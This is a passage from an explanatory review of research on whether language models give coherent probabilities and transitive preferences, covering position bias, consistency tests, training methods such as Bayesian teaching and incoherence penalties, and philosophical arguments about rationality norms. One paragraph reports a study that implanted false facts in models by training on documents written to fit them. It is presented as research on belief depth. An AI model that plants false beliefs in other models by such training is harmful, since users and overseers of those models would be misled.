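With the compact table, Ministral should switch to the riskier option in the example, and Llama 3.1 8B is almost risk-neutral. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B hardly change. Most of these models seem risk-averse in all three formats, but how risk-averse one model is compared with another depends partly on the prompt.

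#### Position and irrelevant options

The models were consistent in other ways. They always favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and when two choices implied a ranking of three investments, the remaining choice agreed with it at least 86% of the time in every model. Most of the inconsistencies came from features of the menu that shouldn't matter.

When both options were the same investment, many models almost always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster treat this as harmless in their main text, since either letter leads to the same investment, but their appendix shows that position also decides some real trade-offs, mainly close ones. They swapped the positions of the options and counted how often an open model chose the same position both times. It never did so when one investment was better on both return and risk, but it did in 14% of pairs that traded return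 against risk and in 42% of pairs that the fitted utility rated as equal.

Adding a third investment that was worse than both others also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Under the conditional logit model, these odds should stay the same, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. On the researchers' index, where 1 means no change, scores ranged from .12 for Gemma 4 to .92 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a single menu, a score of .12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

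That comparison penalizes decisive models heavily, because if a model's preference for A over B goes from 99% to 99.9%, the odds rise about tenfold although its choice barely changes. Gemma 4 had the strongest preferences of the 12 models and Llama 3.1 8B the weakest, so part of the difference in their scores may reflect decisiveness.

Letting models reason before answering didn't remove the position bias. In a check on four open models, the estimated bias grew in all four and changed direction in Qwen 3 8B. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and 14 with it. The risk-aversion parameter β fell in two models and rose in two. These results are compatible with those of Tak and colleagues, because a model can satisfy the axioms better on average and still respond to position. The four models were also small, and they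 reasoned only because the prompt told them to.

### One belief and one utility function

Buchanan and Foster supplied the risks, and Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition that uses only choices to determine whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function for money could explain all of them.

Suppose a model spends its budget on tickets that pay €1 if it rains and tickets that pay €1 if it stays dry:

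| | Budget | Price, rain | Price, dry | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | €10 | €0.60 | €0.40 | 12 | 7 |
| Round 2 | €20 | €0.40 | €0.60 | 14 | 24 |

These choices satisfy GARP. The model could have afforded its round 1 tickets in round 2, but it could not have afforded its round 2 tickets in round 1, when they would have cost €18. Some utility function over combinations of tickets therefore explains both choices.

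If an extra euro is never worth more to a richer agent than to a poorer one, no single probability of rain can explain the model's choices in both rounds. In round 1, the model bought more rain tickets than dry tickets even though rain tickets cost more, which makes sense only if it assigns rain a probability of at least .6. In round 2, it bought more dry tickets even though those cost more, which makes sense only if that probability is at most .4.

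Echenique and Saito's condition extends this reasoning to any number of rounds and outcomes. It applies to any collection of pairs, each with a larger payoff and a smaller one, in which every outcome and every round appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller. The unknown probabilities and the differences between budgets then cancel, so the product of the prices attached to the larger payoffs must not exceed the product of the prices attached to the smaller ones. In the example, the larger payoffs are rain in round 1 and dry in round 2, each with a price of .6, and the smaller payoffs each have a price of .4. The choices fail because .36 is more than .16. Choices that pass every such comparison always fit some set of probabilities and some concave utility function, and a linear program can check all the comparisons at once.

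Andrews turns the condition into a score like the efficiency index. One payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a fraction e, and the score is the largest e at which the choices satisfy the condition. In the example, 7 is 58% of 12 and 14 is 58% of 24, so the score is .58.

In August 2026, Andrews wrote that nobody appeared to have run this test, or a related one, on a language model. He considers the diagnosis results suggestive of the kind of conflict the test would detect, but those results depend on the probabilities that models state. The ticket test is also limited because it covers only money and counts ambiguity aversion as a failure, although Echenique and Saito give another version for agents that need money more in some outcomes than in others. The test would take few resources to run, and a researcher could add a question asking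 the model for the probability of rain. If the model answers .5 and then buys more rain tickets than dry ones at the round 1 prices, that purchase contradicts its stated belief.

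## Training models towards coherence and transitivity

Repairing a set of answers leaves the model unchanged, so its next answers may need repairing too. Training changes the model itself, but the reward must be chosen carefully because a model can learn to give answers that are perfectly consistent with each other and still useless.

### Why predicting text isn't enough

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and Dragonevskiy proves that even a perfect predictor can be incoherent. Suppose two authors write equally often about two rivers. One thinks the first river is longer and writes formally 70% of the time. The other disagrees and writes formally 30% of the time. A model that predicts their text perfectly gives "the first is longer" a probability of .7 after a formal question and .3 after an informal one. A bettor who buys a bet on that claim at .3 and sells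 one at .7 is sure to gain .4 on the two bets, or .2 per unit staked.

Changing the answer with the style of the prompt is correct when predicting text, because style is evidence about who is writing, but a user's style isn't evidence about rivers. Training on more text from the same writers wouldn't make the answers agree, since the training objective never compares the answers to two prompts.

*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* describes a related problem in small models trained on artificial text. These models learn what share of the text's authors assert each sentence. If three authors each hold a different one of the three rankings of train, flight and bus from the earlier majority cycle, each author is consistent, but the model assigns every step of the cycle a probability above one half.

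### Training on the model's own text

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tested whether models could remove such conflicts by training on text they had generated. They trained 60 small models from scratch in an artificial language in which each sentence only orders two objects, such as "a comes before b". Each model's training texts came from fifteen simulated authors, who were each consistent but disagreed with one another.

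The model then self-trained for 300 steps. At each step, it continued prompts built from its firmest beliefs and trained on the continuations it had scored highly, mixed with some of the original sentences. Afterward, its credences depended less on the order in which it received two facts and better fit the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities. Its credences in statements and their negations were already coherent before self-training and didn't improve.

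The models also broke a transitivity condition less often. The condition requires the credence in "a before c" to be at least the credence in "a before b" times the credence in "b before c". This is stricter than coherence. The three travel rankings give credences of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are coherent but fail the condition because 1/3 is less than 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

Next, Betz and Richardson taught the models a fact that contradicted something all the authors agreed on. Models that continued self-training accepted the fact and adjusted related beliefs roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. Models that instead trained on the fact and a fixed record of their old beliefs ended up with credences that were near .5 and less consistent. Self-training doesn't seem to make models noncommittal, since coherence and informativeness rose together in the earlier experiments on judgment aggregation. But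 all these experiments used a language with two relation words, which is far simpler than English.

### Imitating a Bayesian program

A model can also learn from a program that updates its probabilities correctly. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the user wanted. The program first treated all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely, then updated their probabilities with Bayes' theorem after every round.

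The researchers fine-tuned three models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant in the examples always knew the user's choice. In the other, the assistant was the Bayesian program, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. They then tested the models on new flights:

| Accuracy after five rounds | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 37% | 38% | 37% |
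| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 61% | 62% | 53% |
| Fine-tuned on the program's guesses | 76% | 75% | 68% |

Random guessing would score 33%, and the program itself scored 81%. Wrong guesses teach better than right answers, probably because an assistant that is right in the first round must be using information that the conversation doesn't contain, so a model can't learn to imitate it. The program's guesses depend only on evidence that the model also has.

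The gain carried over to hotel recommendations and to a web shopping task with real products, where an exact Bayesian calculation would be difficult. However, Qiu and colleagues scored the models' recommendations, and a model could recommend better flights without stating coherent probabilities. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) gives some evidence that the training affects more than the final choice. In a model trained this way, the middle layers encoded quantities from Bayes' theorem, and its recommendations partly depended on them.

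### Rewarding steady beliefs or correct forecasts

Kim and colleagues designed a training loss to stop a model's probabilities from drifting when it answers the same question repeatedly. If the probabilities form a martingale, all later answers have the same distribution given the answers so far. The loss penalises departures from this condition, so that the model starts out close to the distribution it would otherwise reach only after several answers. They report much less drift on multiple-choice questions and no loss of accuracy. However, a model can meet the condition and still give inaccurate probabilities, for example by always giving .99 for rain in a desert.

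Rewarding forecasts that come true avoids this weakness. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes, and that arbitrage violations fell on Paleka and colleagues' tests even though the training didn't target consistency. This is to be expected, because the true probabilities are coherent and the arbitrage profit is the distance from the answers to the nearest coherent set, so if every answer is within .02 of the true probability, the profit can't exceed .02.

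That argument holds only if the model answers all the related questions accurately, and training for accuracy on some of them may not be enough. When Dragonevskiy fine-tuned a small model on true facts alone, its accuracy on other facts rose from 55% to 83%, but its answers to claims and their negations became no more coherent.

### Penalties for incoherence

Andrews proposes to penalise incoherence directly during training. He suggests three penalties:

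- the arbitrage profit from a model's stated probabilities
- 1 minus Afriat's efficiency index for its choices from budgets
- 1 minus the similar score for whether one set of probabilities and one utility function explain its bets

These penalties change gradually with the model's answers, so training can reward a small improvement, whereas a count of violations might not change until a contradiction had disappeared. As with tests of coherence, nobody has to label the correct answers. Andrews also suggests penalizing inconsistent answers to paraphrases of the same problem, and using a second model to search for problems that the first handles badly.

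Andrews proposes this but reports no training runs. He mentions that Lee and colleagues (2025) also propose extra rewards for consistency when training forecasters.

Dragonevskiy did train models with a penalty of the first kind, in a preprint from September 2026. A trader bets against the model's credences, and the model tries to minimise

loss = task error + λ × trader's guaranteed profit + μ × squared error on claims of known truth

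where λ and μ are weights. The trader could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats, one in Russian and one in English. Per unit staked, these bets guarantee

|P(A) + P(not A) − 1| / 2 and |P(A in one format) − P(A in the other)| / 2

The first experiment left out the squared error. Over four runs with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, the typical profit from negations on new claims fell from .237 to .003. But in two of the runs, the model dropped to chance on questions that require chaining two or more comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. Either every credence was .5, or the credences were extreme and agreed with each other but not with the facts.

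### Coherent answers with no information

Both kinds of collapse are perfect solutions to the problem that the penalty sets. Suppose a claim is true and a model gives probabilities for the claim and its negation:

| Answers | Claim | Negation | Profit | Squared error | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always .5 | .5 | .5 | 0 | .50 | .50 |
| Confident and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
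| Informative, slightly incoherent | .9 | .2 | .05 | .05 | .10 |
| Confident and right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The informative answers are the worst of the four if we judge by profit alone. But a user who asks whether it will rain would much rather have .9 and .2 than .5 and .5, which are the same for a desert and a rainforest. Adding the squared error puts the four in a sensible order.

Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem. It would catch a model that always answers .5, because three candidates for one job can't each have a .5 chance of getting it. But the model could give each candidate 1/3 instead. Equal weight on every atom is a coherent distribution however many events the questions cover, and it contains no information about the world.

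In principle, the accuracy term is compatible with the penalty. By the dominance theorem, moving an incoherent set of answers to its least-squares projection lowers the total squared error whichever claims are true. Dragonevskiy also applied the term only to claims whose truth value was known, leaving out claims about invented people and places because .5 is an honest answer for those.

#### The second experiment

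With the squared error included, eight of ten runs avoided collapse. The table shows averages across runs:

| | Before training | Task only | Task and penalty | Task, penalty and squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations | .237 | .282 | .003 | .0015 |
| Profit from two formats | .097 | .116 | .043 | .041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

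The third column comes from the first experiment, which gave the penalty a larger weight. That weight doesn't explain the collapse, because four runs that used the same weight with the squared error reached 95% on chained comparisons. But the second experiment also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the best version, so the squared error may not account for the whole difference.

The penalty was still necessary. Training with the squared error alone reduced the profit from negations only to .118 and left the profit from two formats at .137. The two terms therefore have different effects, at least for answers in different formats.

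Dragonevskiy also replaced the fixed trader with a small network that had to find profitable bets among decoys. The network learned to put 75% of its stakes on real opportunities, and the model became about as coherent as before. Accuracy on chained comparisons was only 74%, so the learned trader made training less reliable.

#### How far the gains carried over

The trader never bet on sets of three claims, such as "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C". Even so, the average profit from these sets fell from .0036 to .0015 in the second experiment, while training on the task alone raised it to .020. Questions that joined two claims with "and" showed no clear gain in the first experiment. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5, the method also worked, though less completely, for a wording of "not" that wasn't used in training.

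Results were less stable at 7 billion parameters. One of four runs collapsed, with 51% accuracy on facts, but a few further runs with different weights did not collapse. Low profit can also be a misleading sign of coherence. Before any training, the larger Qwen model had almost no incoherence on the main measure, partly because it was overconfident, with nearly all its credences close to 0 or 1, even for claims about invented things.

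The preprint has a single author and no outside peer review. It uses claims generated from templates, and nobody has shown that the gains extend to ordinary text. The training also can't remove factual errors, since a model that consistently believes the Earth is flat offers the trader no sure profit.

### Training transitive preferences

For preferences, researchers can correct the training data instead of adding a penalty. Liu and colleagues did this with REPAIR, a method for training judges on pairs of summaries that people have compared. It scores each summary by subtracting its losses from its wins and dividing the result by its number of comparisons, so three wins and one loss give (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. It then ranks the summaries by score and creates new comparisons that all follow the ranking.

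The original comparisons contained few cycles, so Liu and colleagues first reversed 10% of them at random. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the noisy comparisons, on the repaired ones, and on the repaired ones plus questions that asked which summary was worse:

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Same choice after swapping positions | Reverses answer to reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
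| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired, with reversed questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Training on human comparisons, even noisy ones, produced most of the gain in transitivity. The repair added 3.5 points, some of which may have come from doubling the number of comparisons. Better transitivity did not carry over to reversed questions, which improved only when the training included them.

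Removing cycles hardly changed agreement with people, as one should expect. Five summaries can be ranked in 120 ways, all of them transitive, and a penalty on cycles treats the best ranking the same as its exact reverse. If the people who compared the summaries tended to favour long ones, REPAIR would produce a ranking by length with fewer contradictions, and the judge would learn that bias more consistently.

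In one test of untrained judges, Liu and colleagues had models put events in order. Of the ten models that answered directly, Phi-3-mini had the highest transitivity, at 97.2%, and the lowest agreement with people, at 60.2%.

Andrews's penalty for budget choices has the same limitation, since a model that always spends half its money on each of two goods incurs no penalty, whatever the user needs. He cites one training result that uses the same axiom, GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) fine-tuned a model for predicting numerical series on artificial choices that satisfied GARP, and it became substantially better at predicting what consumers would choose. Its predictions were tested against the consumers' actual choices. For a language model that shops for someone, the equivalent test would use evidence of what that person wants.

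## What an incoherent answer says about a model

Suppose a model gives a probability of .7 for rain tomorrow and .5 for no rain. The two should sum to 1, so at least one is off by .1 or more, whatever produced them. This error alone doesn't show that the model is irrational, just as a drawer isn't irrational for holding two conflicting timetables. To call a model irrational, we have to think that it has beliefs and that those beliefs ought to fit together.

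### Five explanations of a failed test

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher misread the answers | Change the answer format and the reading rule | The conflict disappears |
| Sampling noise | Ask each question many more times | The average conflict shrinks towards zero |
| Different prompts bring out different roles | Fix one role for all the questions | Answers agree within a role but not between roles |
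| No belief or preference lies behind the answers | Challenge the answers and ask about their consequences | The answers give way, and nothing else depends on them |
| The model has inconsistent beliefs or preferences | All of these | Both answers hold up, and both affect other answers and decisions |

A model's confidence is easy to misread because the model can express it in two ways. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is 80% confident that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter*. The model could give the album's title a probability of .8, or always write the title and add that it is 80% sure. Someone who reads only the probability of the title gets .8 in the first case and 1 in the second. Hase and colleagues say that nobody knows which way a given model expresses its confidence, and that training on human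 feedback may move models from the first way to the second.

The explanation from roles is harder to test. Some researchers think of a language model as a simulator of the many people who wrote its training text. On this view, only the simulated people have beliefs, and two prompts can bring out two people who disagree, though each could be coherent. Fixing a role, as Andrews recommends, removes the most obvious differences, but people in the same role, such as weather forecasters, also disagree, and a change of wording might still bring out a different one. Incoherence within a fixed role therefore weakens this explanation without ruling it out.

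An answer alone doesn't show whether a model believes it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in models and measured how deeply the models believed them. They checked whether each fact affected estimates several logical steps away, survived direct challenge, and was represented internally in the same way as the model's real knowledge. Facts implanted by training on documents written to fit them often passed these checks, while facts simply stated in the prompt did not. A researcher could run the same checks on both halves of a contradiction. Suppose a model gives a probability of .7 for rain and .5 for no rain. If it drops the .5 at the first challenge but uses the .7 to plan a picnic, it is hard to see the .5 as a belief.

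### Whether coherence norms apply

Hofweber and colleagues call something arational if no norm of rationality applies to it, as with a toaster, and irrational if it violates norms that do apply, as with a person who holds contradictory beliefs. They argue that a model trained only to predict text is arational, while a model tuned for truthfulness can be irrational.

Their argument starts from what makes something a belief. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but would be mistaken to believe it. A false belief is defective just because it is false, so truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs.

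Text-prediction training counts a model's internal states as successful if they help to predict the next token. The model may build a picture of the world for this purpose, but if a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, the false picture would be the right one for the model to have. Such a model therefore has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. Its training text also contradicts itself, so predicting it well may require incoherent output.

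Further training can change the standard that applies to a model's internal states. When human raters reward truthful answers, these states acquire the function of representing the truth, and so they can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think a camera feed, or training text selected for being true, could have the same effect. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on the states' function.

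Hofweber and colleagues then derive a norm of coherence from the norm of truth. A model whose beliefs are supposed to be true shouldn't have two contradictory beliefs, because they can't both be true. For degrees of belief, they rely on accuracy dominance, the result that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. They apply the norm only to beliefs held at the same time, and not to updating, because they doubt that current models have anything that counts as evidence.

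#### From the training target to the norm

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that training on rewards ties a model to the truth. Raters reward what they believe to be true, and Hofweber and colleagues concede that the training may tie the model to the raters' beliefs instead. They excuse incoherence in a text predictor because its target is incoherent. But if one rater thinks that the first of two rivers is longer and another thinks that the second is, the rewards are incoherent too, and the same excuse applies to the tuned model.

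One possible reply is that the developer wants true answers and uses raters to get them, just as a school uses fallible teachers to teach its pupils the truth. The norm then depends on the developer's purpose. But a company could also train a pure text predictor on ordinary web pages to answer questions truthfully, and the norm would then seem to apply to that model too. The line between the two kinds of model is therefore less clear than the argument requires.

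The argument from accuracy also needs a proper score, and marking answers right or wrong isn't one. If a model says yes to "Will it rain?" 70% of the time and gets a point for each correct answer, it misses out on an average of .3 points per answer if it rains and .7 if it doesn't. Those are the absolute errors of a .7 forecast, and under absolute error, as shown earlier, an incoherent pair of answers can be undominated.

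So the norm of coherence has firmer support for a model trained with a proper scoring rule to make accurate forecasts than for one trained on human ratings. It is reasonable to say that most assistants ought to be coherent because their developers and users want true answers. That claim is about what the model is for and doesn't require it to have beliefs.

### A model trained on controlled text

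Even if the norm applies, an incoherent answer from a tuned model may mean either that the model failed to be truthful or that it succeeded in reproducing contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by controlling how contradictory the training text is.

Hase and colleagues trained a small model with 83 million parameters from scratch on 204 million tokens of artificial text. The text covered 100,000 facts, based on the open database Wikidata, in sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". Each fact had ten sentences, of which at least six gave the correct answer and the others could give a different one. Further sentences labelled claims as true or false, or used "and", "or" and "not".

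The model learned over 90% of the facts, but its probabilities were far from coherent:

| Numbers that should match | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Probability of the claim as a sentence, and of "true" as its label | .40 |
| Probability of "true" for a claim, and 1 minus that for its negation | .22 |
| Probability of "true" for "A and B", and the product for A and B | .34 |
| Probability of "true" for "A or B", and the sum for A and B minus their product | .21 |

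(The last two rows assume that A and B are independent. This is reasonable for claims paired at random, but coherence doesn't require it.)

The way the researchers built the text could explain much of the gap for negations. The labels on plain claims conflicted, but the labels on negated claims were always correct. Suppose seven out of ten labels on a claim are "true" and every label on its negation is "false". A perfect predictor of this text would give "true" a probability of .7 for the claim and 0 for the negation, which leaves a gap of .3.

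This doesn't explain the largest gap well. Claims were labelled true in the text in the same proportion as they were stated, so a perfect predictor's two numbers should match for those claims. Here the model seems not to have learned how "true" relates to the sentence before it. Hase and colleagues likewise conclude that it didn't learn the meanings of the logical words.

They then edited single facts by training the model a little further, and compared the results with those of a program that updates by Bayes' theorem. If a person turns out to have attended a different university, for example, their most likely occupation may change too. The model always learned the edited fact, but when the answer to a related question should also have changed, it gave the right answer only 1% of the time.

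Larger models are better at revising beliefs in reasoning problems. *AGM-Bench* tested seven of them on 2,400 artificial scenarios, and all usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they also changed beliefs unrelated to it. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better but got worse faster over a series of revisions.

Hofweber and colleagues describe the experiment with artificial text as a sign that a model's probabilities track how incoherent its training text is. The published results can't establish this, because the researchers used only one text, with one level of conflict, and didn't tune the model for truthfulness. Conflicting text also doesn't always produce incoherence. Betz and Richardson trained small models on text from authors who disagreed, and the models still gave coherent credences to claims and their negations.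 A better test would train models on several texts with different levels of conflict and then tune some of the models for truthfulness. If the tuned models were more coherent than untuned ones trained on the same text, that would be evidence that the norm has some effect.

### What exploitation arguments don't prove

Another objection is that rationality doesn't require coherence, at least for preferences. AI safety researchers often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the case for coherence is weaker than this.

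The theorems are sound, but none of them proves the claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that satisfying four axioms is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, and it doesn't address exploitation. De Finetti's theorem concerns sure losses, but it constrains only probabilities, so an agent could meet its conditions and have any preferences at all. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but they rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses that one can reject.

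The most doubtful axiom is completeness. Someone might be unable to rank a job abroad against a job near their family because the two jobs offer different things and the person has no set way to trade one off against the other. If they were indifferent, an extra €100 a year would make them prefer the job abroad, so if they still can't rank the two, their preferences have a gap.

A seller might make money from an agent with such a gap by getting it to swap a train ticket for a flight, and then pay €1 to swap back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adopt the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that the agent can have a policy of never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the train ticket, it refuses to end up with the same ticket and €1 less. If the agent's preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming, this policy never makes it act against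 a preference. The policy could do so only if everything still available were worse than something the agent had turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept the better option.

Gustafsson's argument rules out this policy because he assumes that what is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the policy is a reason to doubt his assumption. Another reply is that an agent following the policy starts to act as if it had the missing preference. Once it has given up the train, it treats the flight as better than the train with €1 less. After enough trades, its behaviour might be hard to distinguish from that of an agent with a complete ranking. Even so, the policy protects the agent, so the threat of exploitation alone doesn't show that preferences must be complete.

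The policy requires a record of what the agent has turned down, so it is less help to a language model that handles each offer in a new chat. It also doesn't justify cycles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that many decision theorists require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that someone could fill the gaps and get a coherent whole. An agent that prefers the train to the flight and has no view on the bus meets this requirement, since the bus can go anywhere in the ranking. If the agent also prefers the flight to the bus and the bus to the train, it doesn't, because no ranking contains all three preferences.

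However, forced choices can make missing preferences look like cyclic ones. Suppose a model prefers the train to the flight but has no preference between the bus and either of them. If it has to choose anyway and picks at random, it will choose the flight over the bus and the bus over the train a quarter of the time, which completes a cycle. A fairer test would let the model say that it has no preference.

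### Coherence within one task

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a single ranking of everything would be a bad goal for AI systems. People's preferences have gaps, and a system without such gaps would push its users towards outcomes they haven't yet made up their minds about. A system that added up its successes across all its tasks would also have a reason to steer people towards easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest systems with complete preferences within each context and none between contexts.

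This is a good objection to pooling answers from different roles, or to expecting one utility function to cover outcomes as different as getting a kayak and an asteroid strike. It is a much weaker objection to tests within one task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other in narrow decisions, such as buying groceries or planning travel. An assistant that books trips should be able to rank a train, a flight and a bus for a given traveller.

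Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' other objections also bear more on how to use a test than on whether to run it. They cite a proof that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can comply with the axioms in a reasonable amount of computing time. Hase and colleagues make a similar point about beliefs, since an agent that spent all its effort keeping them consistent would get nothing else done. Both are reasons to measure the size of a violation instead of demanding perfection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that we learn little about an agent's behaviour from knowing that it maximises utility, because even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. A pass is therefore weak evidence of anything good, but a failure is more informative, because if a traveller has a definite ranking and the assistant's choices form a cycle, at least one of those choices goes against what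 the traveller wants.

### What exploitable answers cost

Coherence matters in practice whether or not models have beliefs. Suppose a company lets a model set the price of weather insurance. In one chat, the model charges €50 for a policy that pays €100 if it rains, and in another, €40 for a policy that pays €100 if it stays dry. A customer who buys both pays €90 and is certain to receive €100, which makes the pair a Dutch book. The company loses €10 whether the cause was a bad prompt, a change of role or a real contradiction in the model's beliefs.

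Random noise can be just as expensive. If each quote varies between €40 and €60, the average prices are coherent, but a customer can keep asking until both policies cost €40. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chadwick and colleagues, who observe that Dutch books and money pumps can directly exploit models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. Conflicting answers to paraphrases are also a risk, because customers can choose their own wording.

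Someone who asks a single question about tomorrow's weather doesn't face this risk, because they never see the conflicting answer and only need the one they get to be accurate. A company that buys, sells or sets prices through a model does face it, and needs to know the cause of the incoherence mainly to choose a remedy. If the cause is noise, averaging several answers before quoting a price would deal with it. If the model is answering as different people, giving it a fixed role might stop that. If the model has two conflicting beliefs, the company needs to correct the prices as a set or retrain the model.
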